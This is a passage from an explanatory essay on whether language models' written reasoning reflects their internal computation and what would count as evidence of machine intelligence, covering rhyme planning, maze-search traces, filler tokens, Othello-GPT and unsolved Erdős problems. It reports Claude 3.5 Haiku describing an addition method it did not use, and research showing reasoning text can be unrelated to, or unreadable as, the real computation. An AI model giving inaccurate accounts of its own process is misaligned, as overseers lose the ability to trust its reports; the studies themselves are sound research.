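This activity could be a by-product with no effect on the writing, so the researchers also changed it. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, adding "green" changed the next line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The whole line changed, as one would expect if the model was writing towards its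 last word. In the carrot poem, the "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", which set up the comparison.

The method failed in 30% of cases, and one line is a short distance to plan ahead. But the result is hard to explain if the model's computation involves only the next word, and later work found similar results in other models. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 openly available models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 1,050 lines from ten rhyme families. Using a simpler method, the researchers averaged a network's activity over lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to push the model from one rhyme towards the other. This changed the rhymes across the models they tested.

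In the paper, models prepared in the same way when they answered questions. If the answer was going to be "elephant", the network represented the word by the end of the question, which made it more likely to write "an" first. The choice of "an" therefore depends on a word that hasn't appeared yet, though a reader would see it as a minor point of grammar. Even models with about a billion parameters do this, so planning a word ahead can't require the full abilities of a large model.

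The rhymes and the guessing games differ in what the written text determines, which is why their results only seem to conflict. From "grab it", a network can work out that "rabbit" would make a good ending, and it will get the same result each time it processes those words. The text of a game of twenty questions doesn't determine whether the object is a lamp or a car, and a random choice between them would be lost after the current step unless the model wrote it down. A model can therefore keep an unwritten plan from one step to the next only if it follows from the text so far.

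### Correct answers after irrelevant steps

Many recent models write reasoning text before they answer a question. This text often reads like someone working through a problem, so it seems to show the model's computation directly.

A small example from the Anthropic research gives a reason for caution about inferring a model's computation from its text. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. Inside the network, some features estimated roughly how large the sum was while others worked out that it had to end in 5, and the network combined the two. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned from human writing to explain addition this way, but it had learned to add by a different method.

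That explanation came after the answer, whereas reasoning text comes before the answer and can affect it. DeepSeek's researchers drew attention to a passage in which their R1 model wrote "aha" partway through a problem, as though it had suddenly understood something. *Position* (2025), by Subbarao Kambhampati and others, argues that people shouldn't interpret such text as thinking. This is hard to test on R1 because nobody can check pages of ordinary English against an agreed standard of correct reasoning.

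Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, a group that includes Kambhampati, therefore used a task in which a program can check every step. They trained small models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before each path, the models learned to write out the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

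f = g + h

Here *g* is the distance travelled from the start and *h* is an estimate of the distance left, calculated as the number of rows plus the number of columns between the cell and the goal. The written steps record each cell when A\* adds it to its list of places to explore and again when A\* finishes with it. A checking program can replay these steps and reject any that pass through a wall, jump to a non-adjacent cell or otherwise break the rules.

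The researchers then made a second training set from the same 500,000 mazes and correct paths, but shuffled the intermediate steps among the mazes. Each example contained a maze, then a search through an unrelated maze, then the correct path through the first maze.

| Training mazes | Intermediate steps in training | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Correct paths, unfamiliar caves | Correct paths with valid steps, same kind of maze |
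|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | Not applicable |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | From other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| With loops | From other mazes | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0% |

Models trained on irrelevant steps did at least as well as those trained on correct ones in every comparison in the table, and far better than the model trained without steps. (On one other type of maze, correct steps had a small advantage, 54.0% to 52.6%.) When the models trained on irrelevant steps answered correctly, the steps they had written first were never a valid search of the maze. A reader who knew A\* could follow each step without learning anything about how the model had found the path.

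Even models trained on correct steps could reach correct answers through invalid ones. Valmeekam and colleagues gave one of these models problems that needed longer searches than any it had seen in training. It solved only 16.2% of the hardest group, and its steps were valid for about half of those it solved. Another model had been trained on correct steps in mazes with loops. After further training that rewarded correct paths, its accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

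The checking program marks a search invalid if even one step is wrong, so many of these invalid searches may have been nearly right. But this wouldn't explain why irrelevant steps worked so well in training.

The contribution of the irrelevant steps is less clear. They still listed neighbouring cells on a grid of the same size and followed the format of A\*, so they may have taught the models something about mazes in general. When the researchers swapped the steps in only some of the training examples, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the proportion of swapped steps increased. They concluded that consistency matters more than correctness, which fits the results but doesn't explain how consistently irrelevant steps help a model find a path.

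The length of reasoning text can also mislead readers, who tend to assume that a model writes more when it finds a problem harder. For a model trained on mazes without loops, search length closely matched difficulty on mazes of that kind, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean that the two orders matched perfectly). On mazes with loops, which it had not seen in training, the correlation was 0.02. The correlation fell because the model had learned how long a search usually is for the familiar kind of maze.

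These were small models with a single task. The researchers report largely similar results after giving an existing 8-billion-parameter Qwen model the same kinds of training, but mazes are still much simpler than most problems people give chatbots.

### Counting to a hundred before answering

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, published in July 2026, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda tested text that, unlike irrelevant steps, doesn't even look like work on a problem. They gave thirteen models arithmetic problems and prevented them from writing any reasoning. In one condition the models answered immediately, and in the other the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared between the question and the answer. This filler was the same for every problem, so it contained no information about any of them. Ten worked examples showed the models the format.

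| Model | Arithmetic in several steps, without and with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9%, 13.4% | 42.2%, 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 improved most, from 61.7% to 91.7% on multi-step arithmetic. But its provider doesn't let outsiders write the start of a reply, so the researchers couldn't insert the filler themselves, and they warn that this may have biased the result.

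One possible explanation is that the filler lets the network do more computation. The network processes every token in its input, and when it processes the number 57 in the filler, it can also use the earlier question. It can then use the results when it processes later tokens. If so, the network could be working on a multiplication while the screen shows only a count from 1 to 100.

Baherwani and colleagues also found evidence that extra work on the problem can't fully explain why filler tokens help. In one experiment with a Qwen model, they blocked the filler tokens from using anything that came before them, including the question. Some filler still improved the model's multiplication, so the improvement in that case couldn't have come from such work. The type of filler also mattered: lists of animals or fruits made another Qwen model abandon the answer format and get almost everything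 wrong.

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, put meaningless text, such as a long row of slashes, before the question. A standard language model can't use later text when it processes an earlier token, so it couldn't work on the question while processing the slashes. All six models still improved slightly, by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points on one set of mathematics problems and by 0.2 to 5.2 points on a harder set from the AIME, an American competition. The harder set has only 30 problems, so the largest gain is between one and two more correct answers. Shi and colleagues traced the effect to a shift in the network's internal activity and got similar gains by shifting the activity directly, without the slashes.

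Meaningless text can therefore improve answers, but researchers haven't established how much of the improvement comes from hidden work on the problem. The gains are small compared with those from ordinary reasoning text on the same problems, which suggests that the content of reasoning text usually helps.

### Tokens as the state of a computation

As a way to think about these results, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory of the work every ten seconds. In each interval, the solver can read the board and add one word. A sensible solver would write down intermediate results, perhaps in abbreviations only they understood, and leave out most of the mental work that produced them.

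A language model is in a similar position, because only the text passes from one token to the next. (Programs store some of the network's earlier calculations to save time, but the network could recompute all of them from the text.) Levy and colleagues therefore describe the tokens as the state of a computation, meaning the information the process needs to continue. They distinguish this role from the meaning a person finds when reading the tokens as English.

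They illustrate the difference with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that appears in many counting problems. Each number comes from all the earlier ones:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀, with C₀ = 1

Suppose a program writes the Catalan numbers one at a time, producing 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It uses all five earlier numbers to compute 42, since 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. Someone who saw only the list would not see these multiplications and could not be sure how the program had found 42.

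The program could also add 10 to every number before writing it and subtract 10 after reading it. It would work just as well, but the list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a reader who took those numbers literally would misunderstand all of them. Levy and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could likewise serve a different purpose for the model than the one it describes.

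This shows what is possible, but not what models normally do. A model trained on trillions of tokens of human writing already uses words in roughly their usual senses, and would need extra learning to use a private code. Levy and colleagues raise this point themselves and leave open how far models depart from ordinary meaning. Their account fits the maze experiments, but it would also have fitted the opposite result, because correct steps can carry the state of a computation too. The account is therefore more useful as a reminder that a text can have two roles than for predicting which texts will help.

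### Steps whose content matters

Other experiments show that models do use the content of some steps. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) kept only the numbers and symbols in the steps for multiplication and another calculation task. The models did almost as well as before, so the intermediate results seemed to matter much more than the sentences around them. The paper also tested replacing each intermediate number with a single special token. Models trained on these tokens were slightly better at multiplying five-digit numbers than models trained on the ordinary steps, but worse at the other task, where the tokens had to store larger numbers.

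The model could use the special tokens even though a person couldn't read them, much as an efficiently coded message looks like noise to anyone without the code. Baherwani and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which models learned through trial and reward to reason in an abstract language that people can't interpret.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, found that some ordinary words matter as well. They measured how closely a network's internal activity at each token was related to its activity when it read the correct answer. The relationship was usually weak but rose sharply at less than 5% of the tokens, where the network's activity mostly corresponded to words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". When the researchers blocked these words, the models solved noticeably fewer problems, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen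 tokens had little effect.

"Wait" may help because a correction or another attempt often follows it in human writing, so a model that has written it is more likely to check its work. The word would then be useful in roughly its ordinary sense, whether or not anything in the network resembles a person's hesitation. The comparison with blocking random tokens is less informative than it seems, because blocking tokens that a model would rarely have written can't do much harm.

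These results seem to conflict with those from the mazes and with each other, since the words between the numbers hardly mattered in one experiment and some of them were crucial in the other. This may be partly because the researchers changed the text at different times. The maze models had irrelevant steps throughout their training and could learn to find paths without relying on the content of the steps. Qian and colleagues removed words from models that had already learned to use them. A model that learned a task with meaningful steps may depend on them even if it could have learned the task without them. The tasks also differ. Multiplication follows a fixed procedure, so the next step is always clear, whereas a competition problem may require a model to abandon one approach and try another.

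How readable a text is and how much it helps the model compute can therefore vary independently. In ordinary reasoning text they often go together, because people can read the intermediate results that help the model. But the count to 100 was readable and did not show the multiplication. The special tokens carried numbers that no reader could recover. When a model writes a page about its own thoughts unprompted, a reader can follow every sentence without learning what the network computed to produce it. A page of gibberish might contain results that the model can use, which could be tested by changing the gibberish and seeing whether the answer changes.

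## What would count as evidence of intelligence

A transcript about cosmic unity and a correct proof may impress a reader equally, but the proof is much better evidence of intelligence. Bayes' rule, which came up with the Indus script, shows how much better. If E is something an observer sees a system do, then

odds of intelligence after E = odds before E × P(E | intelligent) / P(E | not intelligent)

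Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. A pattern supports intelligence only so far as it is likelier with intelligence than without.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is intelligent, and the system then writes about consciousness without being prompted. If 90% of intelligent systems and 90% of unintelligent ones would do the same after similar training, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the chance is still 20%. Twenty more transcripts on the same theme would leave it at 20% for the same reason.

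Suppose the probability that a system is intelligent starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the system then solves a problem that is new to it. If intelligent systems solve half of such problems and unintelligent ones solve 1%, an intelligent system is 50 times as likely to succeed. The odds become 50 to 4, a probability of about 93%. If the system had failed, the probability would have dropped only to about 11%, because an intelligent system is about half as likely to fail as an unintelligent one (0.5/0.99).

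The ratio of 50 depends on the problem really being new. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the solution was in the training text, and that any system would reproduce a solution it had seen. The ratio is then

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 5

and the observer ends at about 56% instead of 93%. Help from a person or a large number of unreported attempts would also lower the ratio, because either gives an unintelligent system another way to produce the answer. (Intelligence comes in degrees, of course, but the same calculation works for any two levels of ability.)

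### Whether conversation is enough

Alan Turing thought that sustained conversation under questioning was enough. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss, with the imitation game. In his examples, the interrogator goes beyond small talk and asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the next move in a chess ending. To the objection that a machine might pass without thinking, Turing replied that we judge other people by their behaviour too, so anyone who rejects that evidence should also doubt that other people think.

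In the five-minute games described earlier, interrogators often judged by style. A defender of Turing can reply that the questioning was weak, and that an expert with several hours and a supply of hard problems would be much harder to fool. This is a good reply, but passing such a test depends less on seeming human and more on solving the problems.

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no amount of conversation could be enough to show intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass Turing's test, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence would belong to the people who compiled the conversations.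 It therefore matters how a machine produces its answers, as well as what they are.

Nobody could build Block's lookup table. If a conversation has 500 words and there are only ten sensible choices for each word, the table needs 10⁵⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew this, but his claim was about what intelligence is, and even an impossible machine can be a counterexample to a definition. The full table is not a serious explanation of a real machine's output, though. A language model with a few hundred billion parameters must compute most of its answers in some other way. It may still have memorised some of them, so a smaller version of Block's worry applies to studies of what models can do.

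Dennett was more permissive, arguing in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by treating it as though it has them. People who play chess against a computer, for example, can often guess its move by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, without knowing anything about its code. Critics object that, by this test, a thermostat believes the room is cold. Dennett accepted this, but put the thermostat at the bottom of a scale. Talk of beliefs adds almost nothing to a description of its switch, whereas we have no other practical way to predict what a person will do.

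His criterion can also count against a belief. Someone who assumes that a model playing twenty questions has thought of a lamp will predict wrongly when a regenerated game ends with a car.

### Understanding is a different question

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person follows rules for matching shapes and passes out answers that a native speaker would find perfectly good, without understanding a word. A computer also handles symbols by following rules about their shape, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

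The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person in the room is only one part of the system. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle answered that if the person memorised the rule book and left the room, the person would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply think the memorised rules might amount to a second mind that the person can't access. At this point, both sides are relying on intuitions about a very strange case.

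Searle assumed that the Chinese room gives good answers. If engineers sent in new problems and received designs that worked, the room would be solving those problems whether or not anything in it understood Chinese. His argument therefore doesn't count against intelligence in the working sense, an ability to solve varied and new problems.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends by them, which usually involves things outside language. They argued that a system can't learn this relation from the form of text alone, because the text contains only the words. In their example, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns the patterns in two people's messages and starts to reply in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other person reports a bear attack and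 asks what to do with some sticks, it can't help because it knows nothing about bears or sticks.

One reply is that text carries a lot of information about the world because people write about the world. Chatbots can now give reasonable advice about bears. Bender and Koller could answer that the advice came from people who knew about bears, so it is important to test models on situations that nobody has written about. Their original argument was about systems trained only on the form of text, and it covers fewer systems than it did in 2020 because some models now also learn from images or from rewards for code that runs.

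*Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a short commentary, takes the opposite view and treats competent use as what matters. It asks whether all 800 million of ChatGPT's weekly users are unable to tell competent language from parroting. The number of users is poor support for this view, given how easily ELIZA's users misjudged that program. Evidence of what people can get done with a model would be better support.

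### More with less

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, set a higher standard for intelligence by distinguishing it from capability. A calculator is very capable, and its designers gave it many efficient methods for arithmetic, but it can't recognize an analogy between two methods or adapt one to a new purpose. A physicist can take the inverse square law, which describes how gravity weakens with distance, and apply it to electric charge and sound. Intelligence in this sense is the ability to explain a growing number of things with a small set of ideas, whereas a collection of calculators has to grow in order to do more.

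They argue that language models show emergent capability at best. They also point to a kind of learning that they say nobody has demonstrated in a language model. Monkeys and people can both learn two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols by trial and error, and in both, a similar structure then appears in the activity of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. People can also acquire this structure within minutes when someone explains the task in words.

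A critic could say that Krakauer and colleagues have built efficiency into the definition. A system that used enormous resources to solve many kinds of new problem would be intelligent in the working sense but not in theirs. Their rule is stricter because brute force can solve almost anything if there is enough of it, and an efficient solution is a sign that the solver found some structure in the problem. But an inefficient solution can still depend on a good idea, so efficiency alone doesn't show whether a solution came from brute force.

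They also argue that a model's outward behaviour can't show whether its network has reorganised itself around simpler ideas. Someone has to look inside.

### A board inside the network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked inside a small language model that had learned to continue games of Othello. Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs already on the board, which may have changed several times since the discs were placed.

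The model was trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as C5 and D6. Each square was one of 60 tokens, and nothing in the data indicated that there was a board, that C4 was next to C5 or that discs had colours. On new games, the model's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02% on games outside its training data.

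The researchers then trained a separate classifier to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, it misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of classifier misclassified about 26% when applied to an untrained network, so the classifier can't have been working out the board by itself.

In the most important step, the researchers changed the network's internal activity until the classifier read one square as black instead of white. They then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked equally well on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors, compared with 2.59), where the network couldn't have been recalling a game from training.

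Later studies found the board in a simpler form. Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complicated classifier, because simple linear ones were wrong about more than 20% of squares. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Neel Nanda and co-authors discovered that the linear classifiers did poorly because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. A linear classifier can easily read the board in those terms. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports linear information about the board even in networks with a single layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board's layout.

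Sceptics doubt that the network has anything like a compact model of the game. Krakauer and colleagues cite a study that found a large "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that together give the right colours. This is a serious objection for anyone who ties intelligence to doing more with less. Krakauer and colleagues also say there is only weak evidence that the board affects the network's moves, which seems too harsh given the results on impossible positions. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) objects that the board applies only to the game the network was trained on.

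Othello-GPT isn't intelligent in the working sense, because it can do only one thing. But the experiment shows that training a network to predict the next token can produce a representation of whatever generated the tokens, not only a record of which tokens tend to follow which. Here the network represented the board, which a reader would never see in the list of moves.

### Meaning recovered from nonsense

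Othello is far simpler than language. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) tested what large models can do with English when most of the meaning seems to be missing. They replaced nearly all the nouns, verbs and other content words in a passage with invented ones, but kept numbers, word order, small words such as "the" and "if", and endings such as "-ed". A model then had to translate the result into ordinary English.

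One passage came from a sports article published the same day, so it couldn't have been in the training text. In the original, a player had 88 receptions for 884 yards with the Dolphins. In the altered version, he "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs with the Phlal". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the receptions and the yards, but named the Eagles instead of the Dolphins. It probably recognised American football from the numbers and filled in the rest from what it had learned about the sport. Later in the passage, it recovered a one-year deal for $12 million.

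Some of the errors were serious. "Relative mediocrity" became "steady growth", which reverses the writer's opinion. In another passage, a Reddit user had asked whether a kind of Dutch bacon was safe to eat raw, and OpenAI's o3 turned this into a question about MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", the translation became a question about Dutch smoked beef.

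A process that counted neighbouring words couldn't do any of this, because it would never have seen the invented ones, so the result is strong evidence against that simple explanation. It is much weaker evidence about how often models succeed, since Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas presented only a few examples and left the full results for later. They also plotted embedding similarity scores for 150 other passages, but without a baseline from unrelated passages of the same kind. The baseline matters because two sports reports will be somewhat similar even if one isn't a translation of the other.

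Memory may also have helped with some passages. One, from a published paper, explained how US federal law overrides state law, using a Massachusetts law on hearing aid labels as its example. The researchers replaced every content word with "BLANK", and Gemini 3 Pro still produced a passage about federal law that mentioned Massachusetts, though nothing in the blanked text pointed to that state. The model wrote about cigarette packages instead of hearing aids, so it probably hadn't memorised the whole passage. The name may have come from a well-known Supreme Court case over tobacco advertising, which Massachusetts lost in 2001.

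Guessing a sentence's content from its grammar is useful when words are missing, but researchers at MIT found that it leads models to make mistakes when the words are there and mean something else. The researchers replaced words in questions with synonyms, antonyms or random words but kept the grammar. Models often still gave the answer to the original question, even when the new question was nonsense. When the researchers kept the meaning and changed the grammar, the models often failed.

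Eryk Salvaggio, in an essay summarised by Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026), objects that models transform text that people have written. That was true here, since a person wrote each passage and much of its structure survived the replacement. But working out what a damaged passage meant was still a problem to solve, and the model contributed most of the solution.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is part of intelligence, not an alternative to it. They note that adults who can correctly define an even number sometimes call 798 odd, so people don't simply apply definitions either. Calling a model a pattern matcher is therefore a weak objection unless the critic specifies which patterns it can match and where it fails.

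### Languages that nobody speaks

In the nonsense passages, the most familiar reading was usually the right one. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks designed so that the familiar continuation would be wrong. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender and others, and many people now use it to mean that a language model only repeats surface patterns from its training text.

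The researchers described the rules of invented languages in ordinary English, without examples of correct output, and collected 50 responses per rule from GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two modes of a Qwen model. One set of tasks used three kinds of prompt. The first asked for an ordinary English story. The second asked for the same but also listed letter pairs that are rare in English. The third presented those letter pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models only echoed what was in the prompt, the second and third kinds would have similar effects.

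| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, with the list in the prompt | Story in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with reasoning text | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

The figures are the median share of letter pairs in a response that were rare, after the researchers removed extra text around the story. The list had a small effect by itself and a very large one when the prompt included an instruction to use it. Results for Llama, the only model not trained as an assistant, did not differ reliably between the two prompts.

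In other tasks, models had to add an irrelevant second verb and mark it with the ending "-qw", or translate sentences into a language with its own symbols and word order. All the models produced some double verbs. Some models produced translations that exactly matched the answer key, including in a version of the task where the correct answers shared no characters with the prompt.

Exact translations are the best evidence in the study, because a system that only combined familiar strings would hardly ever produce them. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts.

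The story results support a narrower conclusion, because a response could score highly by stringing the listed pairs together without telling a story. One of the translation tests only required outputs to be closer to the answer key than random strings were, which is an easy standard. The three sets of tasks come from a larger project with fourteen rules, and the results for the rest aren't out yet. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some abstraction occurs under some conditions, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming models understand as people do.

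*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that models learn impossible languages, such as English written backwards, as easily as real ones, whereas people don't. If so, a model's success with invented languages is weak evidence of how people learn to speak. But this wouldn't count against intelligence in the working sense, since being able to learn a wider range of rules than a person can doesn't make a system less able.

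The study is also relevant to what Krakauer and colleagues said about learning from instruction. After reading a description, the models changed what they wrote, as a person might, but nobody has checked whether the description also reorganised anything inside the networks.

### Problems that nobody had solved

With invented languages, someone still has to decide what counts as following a rule. A mathematical proof is either correct or not, and a computer can check it if the author writes it in a formal language such as Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI used this kind of checking in a test of unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website of problems from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 that were still open in August 2026, he chose 68 that seemed especially hard and interesting.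 He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal.

Five models each had one attempt at each of 68 problems, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. They had no internet access and no human help. GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

In one of the two problems, *n* different whole numbers are added together in pairs, and the different primes that divide at least one of the sums are counted. Erdős's problem was whether the smallest possible count grows faster than the logarithm of *n*. GPT-6 Astra took 16 hours and $247 to prove that it does. It also found that the conjecture in the other problem, about colouring infinite networks, was false.

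These two results are far stronger evidence of intelligence than any theme in unprompted text, although the model failed on 97% of the problems. Suppose a system with this level of mathematical ability solves 3% of such problems, and a system without it solves one in a million by luck. The likelihood ratio is then 30,000 for a success and 0.97 for a failure, so a failure is only slight evidence against the ability. The copies of Claude Opus 4 reliably discussed consciousness, but a much less able system with the same training might well have done so.

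The test's design keeps the ratio's denominator small. Nobody had published a solution, so the model couldn't have copied one. Lean's checker tests whether a proof is valid, regardless of its style. Bloom chose the problems in advance, and Epoch AI reported the failures along with the successes. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that announcements of AI mathematical results usually omit the failures. Similarly, people shared only the strangest posts from Moltbook.

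A score of zero is weak evidence against the intelligence of the other four models, because nearly all intelligent people would score zero too. A model may also find an argument but be unable to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier solution by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

A sceptic can still ask how much of the solutions was new. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to a known method sometimes solves a famous problem, and the models could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Experts need time to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of old ones. But much of what mathematicians do is rearrange known methods until they solve a problem that other people couldn't, and this meets the "new" part of the working definition. The solutions are weaker evidence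 for the "varied" part, because all 68 problems are mathematical. People also chose the problems, and finding a good problem can be harder than solving it.

The cost of the attempts complicates the comparison with human mathematicians. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, GPT-6 Astra solved three more of the problems, including one that Erdős posed in 1931. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total. Krakauer and colleagues might call this doing "more with more", or achieving more by using more resources. But blind search couldn't have found the proofs at that price, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length.

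Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions were in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. These solutions are as correct as the ones from the controlled test, but it is harder to judge from them how often a model succeeds.

Unprompted output would have revealed almost none of this. The subjects a model writes about most often are a poor guide to its competence, as the scarcity of law in GPT-OSS's output suggested. Repetitive loops are also a poor guide, because capable and weak models both get stuck in them. If a model's unprompted output contains no mathematics, that doesn't show that it lacks mathematical ability, because nobody asked it for any.

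### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

The o3 agent's route-finding algorithm, which it based on ant trails, is a useful case for comparing ways to test promising unprompted output.

1. Repeat the run. If the agent proposes similar algorithms each time, the first result wasn't a fluke. It could still be a habit from training, and the likelihood ratio may be close to 1.

2. Vary the input. The researcher can reword the system prompt without changing its meaning, or change the meaning and keep most of the words. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) cites findings that small changes of format can greatly affect a model's accuracy, and that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". An agent whose idea disappears when the prompt has a different layout probably depended on the layout.

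3. Transfer the idea to a new problem. The agent could receive a map with one-way streets, or a delivery schedule in which the "paths" are orders of work. A memorised description of ant trails would be little help with either. This is also the test closest to what Krakauer and colleagues mean by intelligence, particularly if the agent needs only a small change to its method.

4. Check the result against the world. A programmer can run the algorithm on maps that the agent has never seen and compare it with existing methods. A good explanation can persuade a reader that a bad algorithm works, but it can't shorten the routes. The Erdős problems combined this test with new problems, which is why two successes counted for so much.

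5. Intervene on the internals. If the network represents a certain path as bad, a researcher can try to change that representation and see whether the agent's route changes to match. Researchers have done this with Othello boards and with rhymes. The test is strongest for a system that has already passed the others, since Othello-GPT passed it without being able to do anything except play Othello. It is also the hardest to carry out on the most capable models, because their developers seldom let outsiders examine them. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares everyday reasoning in people and language models, and some of the models did better than people. Without access to their internal mechanisms, the researchers could draw no strong conclusion about whether those models had an abstract model of the world or were matching patterns better suited to the task.
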